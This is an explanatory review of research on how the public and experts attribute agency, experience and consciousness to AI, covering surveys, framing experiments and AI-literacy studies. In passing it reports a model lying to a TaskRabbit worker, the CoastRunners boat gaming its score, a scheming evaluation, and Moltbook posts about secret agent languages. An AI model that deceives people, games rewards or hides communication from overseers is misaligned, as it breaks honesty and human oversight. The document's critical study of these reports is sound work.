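Someone can expect a chatbot to be good at many tasks without thinking that it plans, feels anything or deserves protection. Researchers have asked people about each of these, and the answers differ so much from question to question that a single figure for how much "mind" the public sees in AI would be misleading.

### Four things people may attribute to AI

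Competence is the ability to do a task well. Agency is the ability to think and act, which includes planning, remembering and self-control. Experience is the ability to feel things such as pain, fear or joy. Something has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake, so that people can wrong it.

Someone who says the CoastRunners boat is good at collecting points attributes competence to it, and someone who says it worked out where to find the points attributes agency. Someone who thinks the boat suffers when it catches fire attributes experience to it, and someone who thinks it would be wrong to set it on fire attributes moral standing. The four-step inference from surprise to general intelligence involves attributing agency in the second step and competence in the last two, but it doesn't require people to think the boat feels anything.

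The distinction between agency and experience comes from Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who in 2007 had people judge various entities on a list of mental capacities and found that the capacities fell into two groups. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, describe agency as capacities to do things, such as communicate, plan and remember, and experience as capacities to feel things. People rated a typical human high on both, a dog high on experience but low on agency, and a robot moderate on agency but low on experience. People are more inclined to hold something responsible for what it does if they see agency in it, and more inclined to think that others can harm it if they see experience in it.

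Banks and Li asked people at fairs, shops, campus centres and a museum about AI in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience.

Kara Weisman and colleagues have proposed three groups of mental capacities instead of two: body, which covers sensations such as hunger; heart, which covers emotions such as pride; and mind, which covers abilities such as perceiving and remembering. The two-group model puts hunger and joy together under experience, while theirs separates them. This could matter for how people see a chatbot that talks about its feelings but has no body.

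In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 470 Americans rate language models on 40 capacities and found three similar groups. On a seven-point scale, cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and physiological ones 1.12. The researchers took their list of capacities partly from the work that proposed the three-part model, so their result is not independent support for it.

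The two schemes also place intentions differently. Gray, Gray and Wegner's scheme groups planning with memory under agency. In Chen and colleagues' data, having intentions, thoughts, beliefs, free will and self-awareness grouped with the emotions. These five averaged 2.14 in late 2024, while reasoning, computing, knowing, remembering and having intelligence averaged 5.58.

People were therefore fairly willing to call a language model intelligent but mostly unwilling to say that it intended anything. Laypeople infer intelligence from planning, but many seem to consider language models intelligent without believing that they plan.

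### What surveys have found

The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents about phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. A majority saw some possibility that large language models have it. Each person's answer predicted how far they attributed other mental states that usually involve feeling to the models, so the answers were probably not random.

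In comments published by the University of Waterloo, one of the researchers connected consciousness with the abilities to plan, act intentionally and control oneself, which are essential for moral responsibility. Gray, Gray and Wegner call these abilities agency, and a person could attribute them to a chatbot while denying that it feels anything.

The answers also varied with how often people used language models. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, which compares how people see animals and AI, found that people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to it. This is only a correlation. Using a chatbot might make it seem conscious, or people who already suspect it is conscious might enjoy talking to it more.

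The longest-running evidence comes from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report its first results, from one wave in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 people in total. They recruited nationally representative samples and registered their plans in advance. Sentience here means the ability to have good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering.

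Participants used sliders to rate how far AI had each of four mental faculties. All four averages rose between 2021 and 2023, as did moral concern for AI. ChatGPT came out between those waves, which might explain the rise, though a survey can't show this. Neither the answers to questions about anthropomorphism nor the share of people who thought that some AI was already sentient changed significantly. People may have started to think more highly of AI's mental abilities in general without many of them deciding that it could suffer.

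The researchers recruited two samples for the November and December 2024 wave. The polling company Ipsos and other panels supplied 1,099 people who matched the US population on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Another 1,510 came through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative Sample*, report that the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions.

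| Question | Answer | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | Yes | 17% | 11% |
| | No | 45% | 64% |
| | Not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Are sentient robots or AIs possible? | Yes | 35% | 41% |
| | No | 25% | 25% |
| | Not sure | 40% | 34% |

The Prolific sample knew AI better. For example, 64% had held a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Yet the Prolific sample attributed less mind to AI, averaging 40.6 on the survey's index compared with 45.6, and showed less moral concern for it. Within the AIMS data, more exposure to AI still went with seeing more mind in it, as in Colombatto and Fleming's survey, so something else about the Prolific sample must have outweighed this. The researchers could not explain the gap even after adjusting for age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI.

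Many psychologists, including Chen and colleagues, recruit participants from Prolific. These participants' average ratings are a poor guide to what the whole public thinks, but the difference between two randomly assigned groups can still be informative.

*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further AIMS wave in 2025 and a separate project on how people see 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) summarises that project's findings. On the range from rocks to humans, AI systems fall within a fairly narrow band of perceived mind and moral status, although they differ a good deal within that band. Asking about "robots/AIs" in general therefore obscures some variation, but people apparently don't regard any kind of AI in much the same way as a human being.

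### What "some chance of consciousness" means

Most people in one survey attributed some possibility of consciousness to language models. In another, only 17% said that sentient AI exists, but a further 38% were not sure, so 55% did not rule it out. Both results could be true of a public in which most people leave the matter open and few believe that AI is conscious. In the Prolific sample, however, only 36% did not rule it out. A headline about what "most people" think can therefore depend on how researchers count the undecided and where they find their participants.

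Attributing some possibility of consciousness is also a very low bar. If 60 people out of 100 put the chance that a chatbot is conscious at 1% and the other 40 put it at zero, a majority attributes some possibility, but the average estimate is only 0.6%. To show how many people take the idea seriously, a researcher has to report the whole spread of answers.

People may also mean different things by "conscious". In everyday English, it can mean awake, or aware of what is going on, and a chatbot that responds to what its user types is aware in a loose sense. Surveys reduce this problem by defining their terms or asking about particular feelings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which compares AI researchers with the US public, has separate questions about emotions, self-awareness, free will and intelligence.

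People also don't always behave as their answers suggest. Banks and Li point to research in which people denied that machines had minds but still responded to them socially. Someone may thank a chatbot and feel guilty about interrupting it, then tick "no" when a pollster asks whether it has feelings. Someone else may tick "some chance" and treat the chatbot no differently, since the answer is easy to give and doesn't commit them to anything.

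None of these answers directly shows whether any AI is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates that question from why people think an AI is conscious, because the cues that persuade people need not be the properties that would make a system conscious. The article also describes an earlier survey about conversations with language models, in which emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking did more to make a model seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. The same cue could make a model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others.

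If this is right, an optimiser that finds a brilliant loophole surprises people in a way that doesn't make it seem conscious. A chatbot that unexpectedly said it was unsure of itself, or sad, might do more to persuade people that it has experience, even though this shows far less ability.

### Companions, tools and machines

Chen and colleagues tested whether a short message could change what people believe about language models. They randomly assigned 470 participants, none of them specialists in AI or computing, to watch one of three videos or no video. Each video was less than five minutes long, with the same introduction, conclusion and narrator. The rest of each video was based on one of Dennett's three stances. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them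 as possible companions with agency and intentions.

People who watched the companion video gave cognitive capacities an average rating of 5.00, compared with 4.47 among everyone else. They also rated emotional capacities higher (2.15 against 1.62), but ratings of bodily capacities hardly differed. The video referred to five of the 40 capacities, and some viewers may have repeated what they heard about those, but the difference remained when the researchers left the five out.

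The machine and tool videos did not change ratings of mental capacities. Ratings of emotions had little room to fall because they were already near the bottom of the scale. Ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall, but an explanation of how the models produce text didn't lower them. Perhaps people see no conflict between being a machine and being able to reason. Watching any of the videos did make people more confident in their ratings (4.95 against 4.47 out of 7).

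The researchers repeated the experiment nine months later, in August 2025, with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings. Overall, cognitive ratings fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings for capacities such as intentions and free will barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that cognitive ratings may have fallen because people had become more familiar with the technology. But the two samples may have differed because the researchers now screened participants by how often they used language models instead of how much they knew about AI.

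Participants in the second experiment also answered factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta, either before or after rating the ten capacities. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People who used Theta first gave lower cognitive ratings than those who used it afterwards if they had watched the companion video (5.41 against 5.83) or the tool video (4.79 against 5.33). Across all the groups together, using Theta first made no clear difference.

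The videos also had no significant effect on how often people accepted Theta's answers, which every group did about three-quarters of the time. Viewers of the machine video were more likely than the others to reject self-contradictory answers. Seeing more of a mind in language models did not lead people to rely more on Theta, at least for trivia.

Banks and Li tried something similar with a chatbot called Jackie, which they built on the companion app Replika. Before talking to Jackie for 15 minutes, participants read either that it had a "deep mind and emotion" or that it simulated social functions with no mind behind it. The first description made people somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in step with Jackie, but did not make them less sceptical that it could inspire them or help them become better people.

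### Changing only the words

Critics of writing about AI often object to words such as "think" and "decide". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words matter when the content stays the same. They took seven or eight pages from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch or buy, and edited each set into two versions. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

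The 718 Americans answered questions before and after reading one of these four packets. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the wording has an effect with how probable they are if it has none. This lets them distinguish evidence of no effect from data too weak to support either conclusion.

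When both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on one, which asked whether AI would become as good as human teachers. With 13 measures, one weak result could easily be chance.

To check that a single reading could change people's views, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles warning of AI disasters. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so the experiment could detect changes on those two questions. Even the warnings made little or no difference on some other questions, such as how much responsibility users and developers bear for harm. Those opinions may be hard to shift with any short text, so the lack of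 an effect from wording is less informative on those questions.

Hou and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Chen and colleagues, whose companion video made different claims from their other two videos. Hou and colleagues' paired packets made the same claims in different words. Hou and colleagues also didn't ask participants whether AI thinks or feels, so McDermott's old complaint about names like "UNDERSTAND" could still be right. But their results weaken the case that a few such words push readers towards particular views on jobs or safety testing. Years of reading such words might have a larger effect, as the researchers acknowledge.

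### From intelligence to consciousness and morality

People who judge an AI to be intelligent do not seem to automatically conclude that it is conscious. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish attributions of experience from attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. The large gap between cognitive and emotional ratings in Chen and colleagues' data also suggests that people can accept one without the other. Neither result rules out some influence of perceived intelligence on perceived consciousness. To measure it, researchers would have to make an AI seem more intelligent and then ask participants whether they think it is conscious.

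In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett tested whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral, using nine preregistered studies with 3,895 mostly British participants. The studies concerned whether people thought the AI would understand and care about right and wrong, rather than its moral standing, which is about how people ought to treat it.

In one study, 362 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence rose from very low to superhuman after a breakthrough. The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI was working towards. Participants rated Tom's or OmegaAI's moral competence and moral motivation before and after the breakthrough. Moral competence meant knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action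 was right or wrong. Moral motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about two and a half points for both Tom and OmegaAI. This is reasonable, since predicting the consequences of an action takes intelligence. But people also expected a machine that was better at achieving its goals to have kinder goals. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 1.75 points for OmegaAI and 0.8 for Tom.

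Participants in this study might have guessed that they were supposed to change their ratings after reading about the breakthrough. But in another study, each of 353 people read only one description, of either high or low intelligence, and those who read about high intelligence still gave higher ratings for moral motivation. A simple halo effect, in which one good quality makes everything about someone seem better, doesn't fit all the results. In one study, describing Tom or OmegaAI as more moral raised their intelligence ratings more than describing them as more intelligent raised their morality ratings.

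Myers and Everett think people take a risk when they infer that an intelligent AI will behave well. They cite the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goals. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that a rational agent that understands moral reasons will be moved by them. Myers and Everett accept that today's more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but they attribute this largely to developers training models to behave well. Someone who expects an intelligent AI to behave well may therefore be roughly right for the wrong reason, and would be wrong about an equally capable model without that training.

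Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous in four of the nine studies and less dangerous in two. Participants may have thought that a more intelligent AI would have better intentions but could also do more damage.

These results may not carry over to real systems, because the studies compared extremes, such as very low and superhuman intelligence. An AI too limited to understand harm can hardly want to avoid it, so some of the rise in the moral motivation people attributed to more intelligent AIs may come from how little they expected of the least intelligent ones. People might see much less moral difference between two capable chatbots.

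The participants also had only a description of OmegaAI, which covered how intelligent it was but not what it had done. People who saw the robot cheat at Battleship thought it slightly more intelligent but far less trustworthy. Optimisers' surprising behaviour often looks like cheating, so people who are impressed by a clever loophole may not assume that the system has good intentions.

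## What technical knowledge and experience change

Some studies find that people who know more about AI attribute less to it, and others find the reverse, often because the studies measure different kinds of familiarity. We would expect the first result if people see too much in machines because they don't know how the machines work. The CoastRunners boat supports this explanation, since an engineer who has read the scoring rules is less surprised by the circling than a layperson is.

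### Four kinds of familiarity

People differ in how often they use AI, in their self-rated knowledge of it, in their tested knowledge (how many factual questions about AI they can answer correctly), and in their professional expertise from building or studying AI systems for a living. Someone who talks to a companion app every night may know nothing about how its developers trained it, while an engineer who knows a great deal may never chat with one.

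People who use AI more can even score lower on tests of what they know about it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave 401 online workers a 17-question test about AI and asked how often they had used five kinds of AI tool, such as image generators and writing assistants, in the past six months. People with lower scores tended to report more use, although the correlation was only about −0.28, so plenty of frequent users scored well. Frequent users of language models may therefore not be the people who know most about them. This helps explain how frequent users could attribute more consciousness to the models, as Colombatto and Fleming found, even if technical knowledge makes people more sceptical.

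Confidence can also grow while beliefs stay the same. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who watched a video presenting language models as machines or as tools felt more able to get the models to do what they wanted (5.15 and 5.39 out of 7, respectively) than people who watched no video (4.70). Their ratings of the models' mental capacities did not change. Asking people in a survey how well they understand AI may therefore measure little more than their confidence.

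### Tested knowledge and the sense of magic

Across seven studies, Tully and colleagues mostly found that people who know more about AI are less keen to use it. In one of these studies, 64% of the 301 people they asked on Prolific expected the opposite. The researchers also surveyed 36 executives at a European insurance company, all of whom said they would aim AI products at customers with more AI knowledge.

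The first study compared 27 countries. It estimated how much people in each country knew about AI from an index of AI "talent" that combines job titles, coursework and programming activity, then compared the scores with a 2021 Ipsos poll that asked, for example, whether AI products made people's lives easier. Agreement was about six percentage points lower for each doubling of the talent score. Countries with many AI specialists also tend to be richer and better educated, and adjusting for the United Nations' Human Development Index shrank the link by 40%. The other six studies are more useful here because they tested individuals, and a country's supply of specialists is a poor guide to what its average citizen knows.

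In the second study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test of AI knowledge and then rated how they would use a free chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Students who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings about half a point lower on average. Students who know more about AI may be better students who need less help, so in the third study, with the 401 online workers, the researchers also tested general knowledge. General knowledge correlated with AI knowledge at 0.51, but adjusting for it and for traits such as readiness to adopt new technology did not weaken the link between lower AI knowledge and more use.

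To look for a reason, the fourth study asked a representative sample of 1,006 Americans whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do five things, such as creating a recipe or coming up with a funny story. Those with lower test scores were more willing to choose the AI and agreed more with statements like "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry." This sense of magic statistically accounted for between a tenth and three-tenths of the link between test scores and willingness to choose the AI.

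The fifth study, with 1,000 people, added measures of awe, fear and perceived ability. People with lower scores found AI more magical and felt more awe when they thought about it. They also rated AI as less capable of seven tasks, including composing a song and driving a car, and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. They were still slightly more open to AI products, and the link between lower scores and openness was stronger after adjusting for perceived ability and fear.

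In the sixth study, 1,099 people chose between a human and an AI for 26 tasks. The link was weaker for tasks that people consider objective, and for tasks that don't seem to need distinctively human qualities such as a sense of humour. In follow-up surveys, people with lower scores thought using AI for these tasks was less ethical, and did not think AI was more capable of them.

In the last study, the researchers gave each of 1,006 people one of two lists of tasks from the same ten fields. One list had tasks like writing an opinionated editorial, and the other had tasks like checking facts for a news outlet. People with lower scores were more willing than others to leave tasks on the first list to AI, but less willing to do so for tasks on the second.

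The researchers never taught anyone about AI, so these results don't show that knowing less about AI makes people keener on it. Careless answers could also produce some of the pattern, because a participant who clicks at random will do badly on the test and score near the middle of every other scale. In the third study, average use was about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, so careless participants would have looked like heavier users than average. Attention checks caught some of them, but probably not all.

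Tully and colleagues think that people who know little about AI are more likely to believe it really has human qualities. They might suppose, for example, that an AI that can predict which jokes are funny must have a sense of humour. This is close to the second step of the lay inference, from a surprising act to a mind behind it. However, the researchers measured people's sense of magic and awe rather than this belief, and people can find a conjuring trick magical while knowing it is a trick. The people who knew least probably underestimated AI's abilities, since it could already compose songs and drive cars when the fifth study took place. This result counts against the idea that ignorance leads people to attribute too much ability to AI.

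### AI researchers and the public on machine experience

These studies tested ordinary consumers, few of whom build AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* compares survey answers from May 2024 by 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers who had published in leading conferences or a leading journal. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation did not reveal the topic, so they probably did not join because of an interest in machine consciousness. The survey defined subjective experience as having a first-person view of the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure or pain.

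| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that an AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median chance that no AI ever will | 10% | 25% |
| AI would need it to match a skilled therapist | 43% | 68% |
| AI would need it to be a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| AI would need it to match a skilled teacher | 23% | 38% |
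| AI with it would be more dangerous to humanity | 46% | 59% |
| Governments should ban AI with it | 15% | 31% |
| Governments should regulate such AI now | 41% | 66% |

Both groups gave a median of 2050 for the year by which the chance of AI having subjective experience would reach 50%. The researchers were more doubtful that the AI of 2024 had it, but less inclined to rule out that AI ever would. They also disagreed widely among themselves. Half of them put the chance for the AI of 2024 at 1% or less, while a quarter put it at 10% or more.

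The groups differed more about which abilities require subjective experience. Respondents judged which of 13 tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had such experience. For each task, the public was more likely than the researchers to consider experience necessary. A majority of the public thought so for four tasks, including therapy and judging, but there was no task for which most researchers did.

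This affects how people interpret a surprising success. Someone who thinks a good therapist must have feelings, and then has a helpful session with a chatbot, has to conclude either that the chatbot feels something or that it wasn't doing therapy. Someone who thinks therapy doesn't require feelings can accept that the chatbot is good at it without concluding that it has them. On this evidence, researchers are less likely than the public to infer subjective experience from ability, although they are no more certain that machines will never have such experience.

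The public also wanted more restrictions. For instance, 41% agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. Large majorities of both groups rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such AI. These answers concern only AI that can feel or perceive, so they don't show how either group would regulate AI in general. The survey also doesn't show that technical knowledge caused the differences, since the researchers came from several countries and the public sample was American.

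### Hopes and forecasts

Experts are much more likely than the public to expect AI to do good. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, discussed its survey of over 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 people working in AI. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 51% felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of experts. Yet similar shares of both groups wanted more control and regulation, according to the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

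More experience of AI has not clearly made the public more positive about it. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, though a change in the wording of the question may account for some of the rise. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 52% of adults were still more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. These are national figures, so new users may have become more positive about AI while other people became more worried.

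The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for probabilities instead of feelings. The panel includes over 300 AI experts, 60 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Even so, in the early results both the experts and the public were far less optimistic than industry leaders, and most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed with one another a great deal, which accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

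Surveys like this are easy to misread. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found a mistake involving a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgements, and the institute revised its report.

### Whether experts judge better

Experts may differ from the public because they understand AI better, or because they chose to work on it, earn their living from it and spend their days with others who did the same. People who expected AI to harm society would be less likely to enter the field, so surveyed experts could be optimistic even if technical knowledge never changed anyone's mind. Industry leaders' optimism could come from having the most to gain from high expectations of AI, or from having seen models that nobody else has.

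Comparing forecasts with what happened is a fairer test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. This result combines all four subjects, so it doesn't show how accurate AI experts were about AI, but it is a reason not to assume that knowing a subject makes someone good at predicting it.

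AI experts have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Melanie Mitchell wrote about the field's fallacies because her colleagues had so often promised too much too soon. Her own more cautious view that the field was advancing in fairly narrow areas soon looked dated as language models' abilities became much broader.

Experts can also attribute minds to systems when most of their colleagues don't. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* recounts how a Google engineer announced in 2022 that one of the company's language models had developed subjective experience. Microsoft's head of AI has since called research into the welfare of AI systems "premature, and frankly dangerous". Both men worked at companies that build such systems, so a lack of technical knowledge can't easily explain their disagreement.

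Even sceptical experts talk about machines as if they had minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that experts who describe AI in terms of intentions can assume the understanding or agency that is in dispute. Drew McDermott made much the same complaint about the label "UNDERSTAND" in 1976, so experts still have this habit fifty years later.

### Teaching people how AI works

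A better test of whether ignorance makes people see minds in machines is to teach some people how the machines work and compare them with people who learned something else. The machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiment was a short lesson of this kind, and it did not change ratings of mental capacities. It made viewers only modestly more wary. They accepted Theta's self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

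A video of less than five minutes may be too short to change anyone's idea of what a language model is. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model going through its training, while 133 others received a different lesson. The first group reported higher AI literacy afterwards (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell by 0.43 points in the first group and 0.37 in the second, possibly because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. If so, acting out the training added little to that effect. The results don't show whether either lesson changed how much of a mind people saw in AI.

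Teaching people how voice assistants persuade them does seem to reduce anthropomorphism. Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025), in *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, developed two online courses that taught students about the assistants' humanlike features, their power to persuade and ways to resist it. Students who took the courses saw the assistants as less humanlike. But they had just learned to be suspicious of humanlike features, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

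A course may also have the opposite effect. Han studied 23 people before and after a course in which they used ChatGPT to learn programming and text mining. Afterwards, they anthropomorphised ChatGPT more and trusted it more, but also worried more about privacy. A before-and-after comparison of so few people can't establish that the course caused these changes. The result resembles the correlation between using language models and attributing consciousness to them, and these learners used one for much of the course.

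What people learn probably matters more than how much they learn. Knowing how a language model predicts the next word doesn't settle whether the model can reason or plan, and experts who know this well still disagree. But a student who learns that designers made a voice assistant friendly to make it persuasive has a new explanation for the friendliness that made it seem human.

The equivalent lesson for an optimiser is its scoring rule. Someone who had never heard of reinforcement learning could make sense of the boat after learning that CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets. A person could do well on a 25-question test about AI without knowing this. None of these experiments tested the effect of explaining the scoring, but it would be easy to do. Researchers could explain it to half of the viewers before showing everyone the boat, then ask whether the boat planned its route, how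 intelligent it is and how well it would do at a different game.

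## How surprising AI behaviour reaches the public

Few people have watched the CoastRunners boat, let alone read the game's scoring rules. Most hear about surprising AI behaviour from a news story or a screenshot, which usually leaves out what somebody told the system to do, how many times they tried, which parts of the work they did themselves and how the system behaved the rest of the time.

The story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker is an example. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that a researcher, not the model, suggested using TaskRabbit. The researcher also had to browse the web for the model, which couldn't do so itself. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the model was encouraged to lie. The New York Times later reported the story in an article called "How Could AI Destroy Humanity".

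News stories also tend to leave out repeated attempts. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 safety test in which researchers set out to make models misbehave. Aengus Lynch, who led the work, said that when a model found a harmless way out, the team changed the scenario to remove it. Most of the coverage did not emphasise this. A reader who thinks the models misbehaved at the first opportunity will expect such behaviour far too often, just as a striking result means less when it is the best of 200 runs.

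### Moltbook

In late January 2026, a website called Moltbook opened as a social network for AI agents, which are language models that can use software and act for a while without supervision. It worked much like the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents were supposed to post and people could only watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how, over the next few days, agents appeared to debate whether they were conscious, start a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, publish manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and invent a secret language.

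Elon Musk called a social network for AI the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might overtake human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. He later described the site as a "dumpster fire", according to Fortune (2026). One example of the coverage is Landymore's article *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans*.

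Karpathy shared screenshots of a Moltbook post asking for private spaces where humans couldn't see what the agents wrote. MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it (Business Today, 2026). Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, looked into the three most popular screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist (Kahn, 2026).

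Some agents were promoting their owners' products more openly. Scott Alexander's *Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a prominent agent called Eudaemon_0 that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and preferred an app that turned out to be made by its own user. Another agent declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the site, while somebody sold a cryptocurrency named after it.

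The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 people controlled them. The news site 404 Media found that the same weakness let people post as any agent.

Most of what appeared on Moltbook was dull. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed Moltbook's first three and a half days and found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of all messages were exact copies of others. Seven texts, several of them spam, made up 16.1% of messages. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked at a slightly longer period and found the writing mostly neutral in tone.

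The screenshots misrepresented some subjects more than others. Li counted keywords in the content posted during the site's first four days or so, before it shut down for repairs. By this count, only 0.43% of the content was hostile to humans and 0.75% was about secret languages. But 10.2% was about consciousness, so a reader who thought the agents often discussed it was right. The true figure for consciousness may be lower, because its keywords included words as common as "existence".

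### Working out who was behind the posts

Li tried to separate human influence from the agents' own activity by looking at when they posted. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, which for Moltbook meant every four hours or more. The agent looks at the site, decides whether to post and goes back to sleep. A person can tell the agent to post at any time, which should break the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

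coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Li scored accounts by how much the gaps between their posts varied, and classed those below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 20 hours scores about 1.5. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

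Li then looked for the first appearance of six subjects that had attracted attention, and compared how common each was before and after the shutdown.

| Subject | Timing of the first account | Fall in share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
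| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six subjects was shown to have begun with an autonomous account. However, two of the first accounts could not be classified, and the verdict on hostility to humans rests on the subject's decline after the shutdown. Li takes such a decline as a sign that people had been keeping the subject going. But talk of "my human" declined more than most of the others, and Li attributes that subject to the site's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The mix of users also changed, and advertising increased after the site reopened, which could have reduced the share of every other subject.

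Li also uses the shutdown as the main check on the method. When the site came back, owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that people returned before autonomous agents did. Elsewhere in the paper, Li puts the autonomous share at 47.9% in the days after the restart and explains that scheduled agents had resumed first. These explanations can't both be right. Since every agent needed a person to log it in, an agent's early return may show only that its owner was paying attention.

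The shutdown itself also makes accounts look irregular. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, although the start and end times in the paper's methods are nearly 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, 20 times before a 44-hour gap and 20 times after it, would score about 1.3 and count as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second from the calculation, but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. If it stayed in, the 54.8% is too high, and the early returners may have looked irregular partly because they had also posted before the shutdown.

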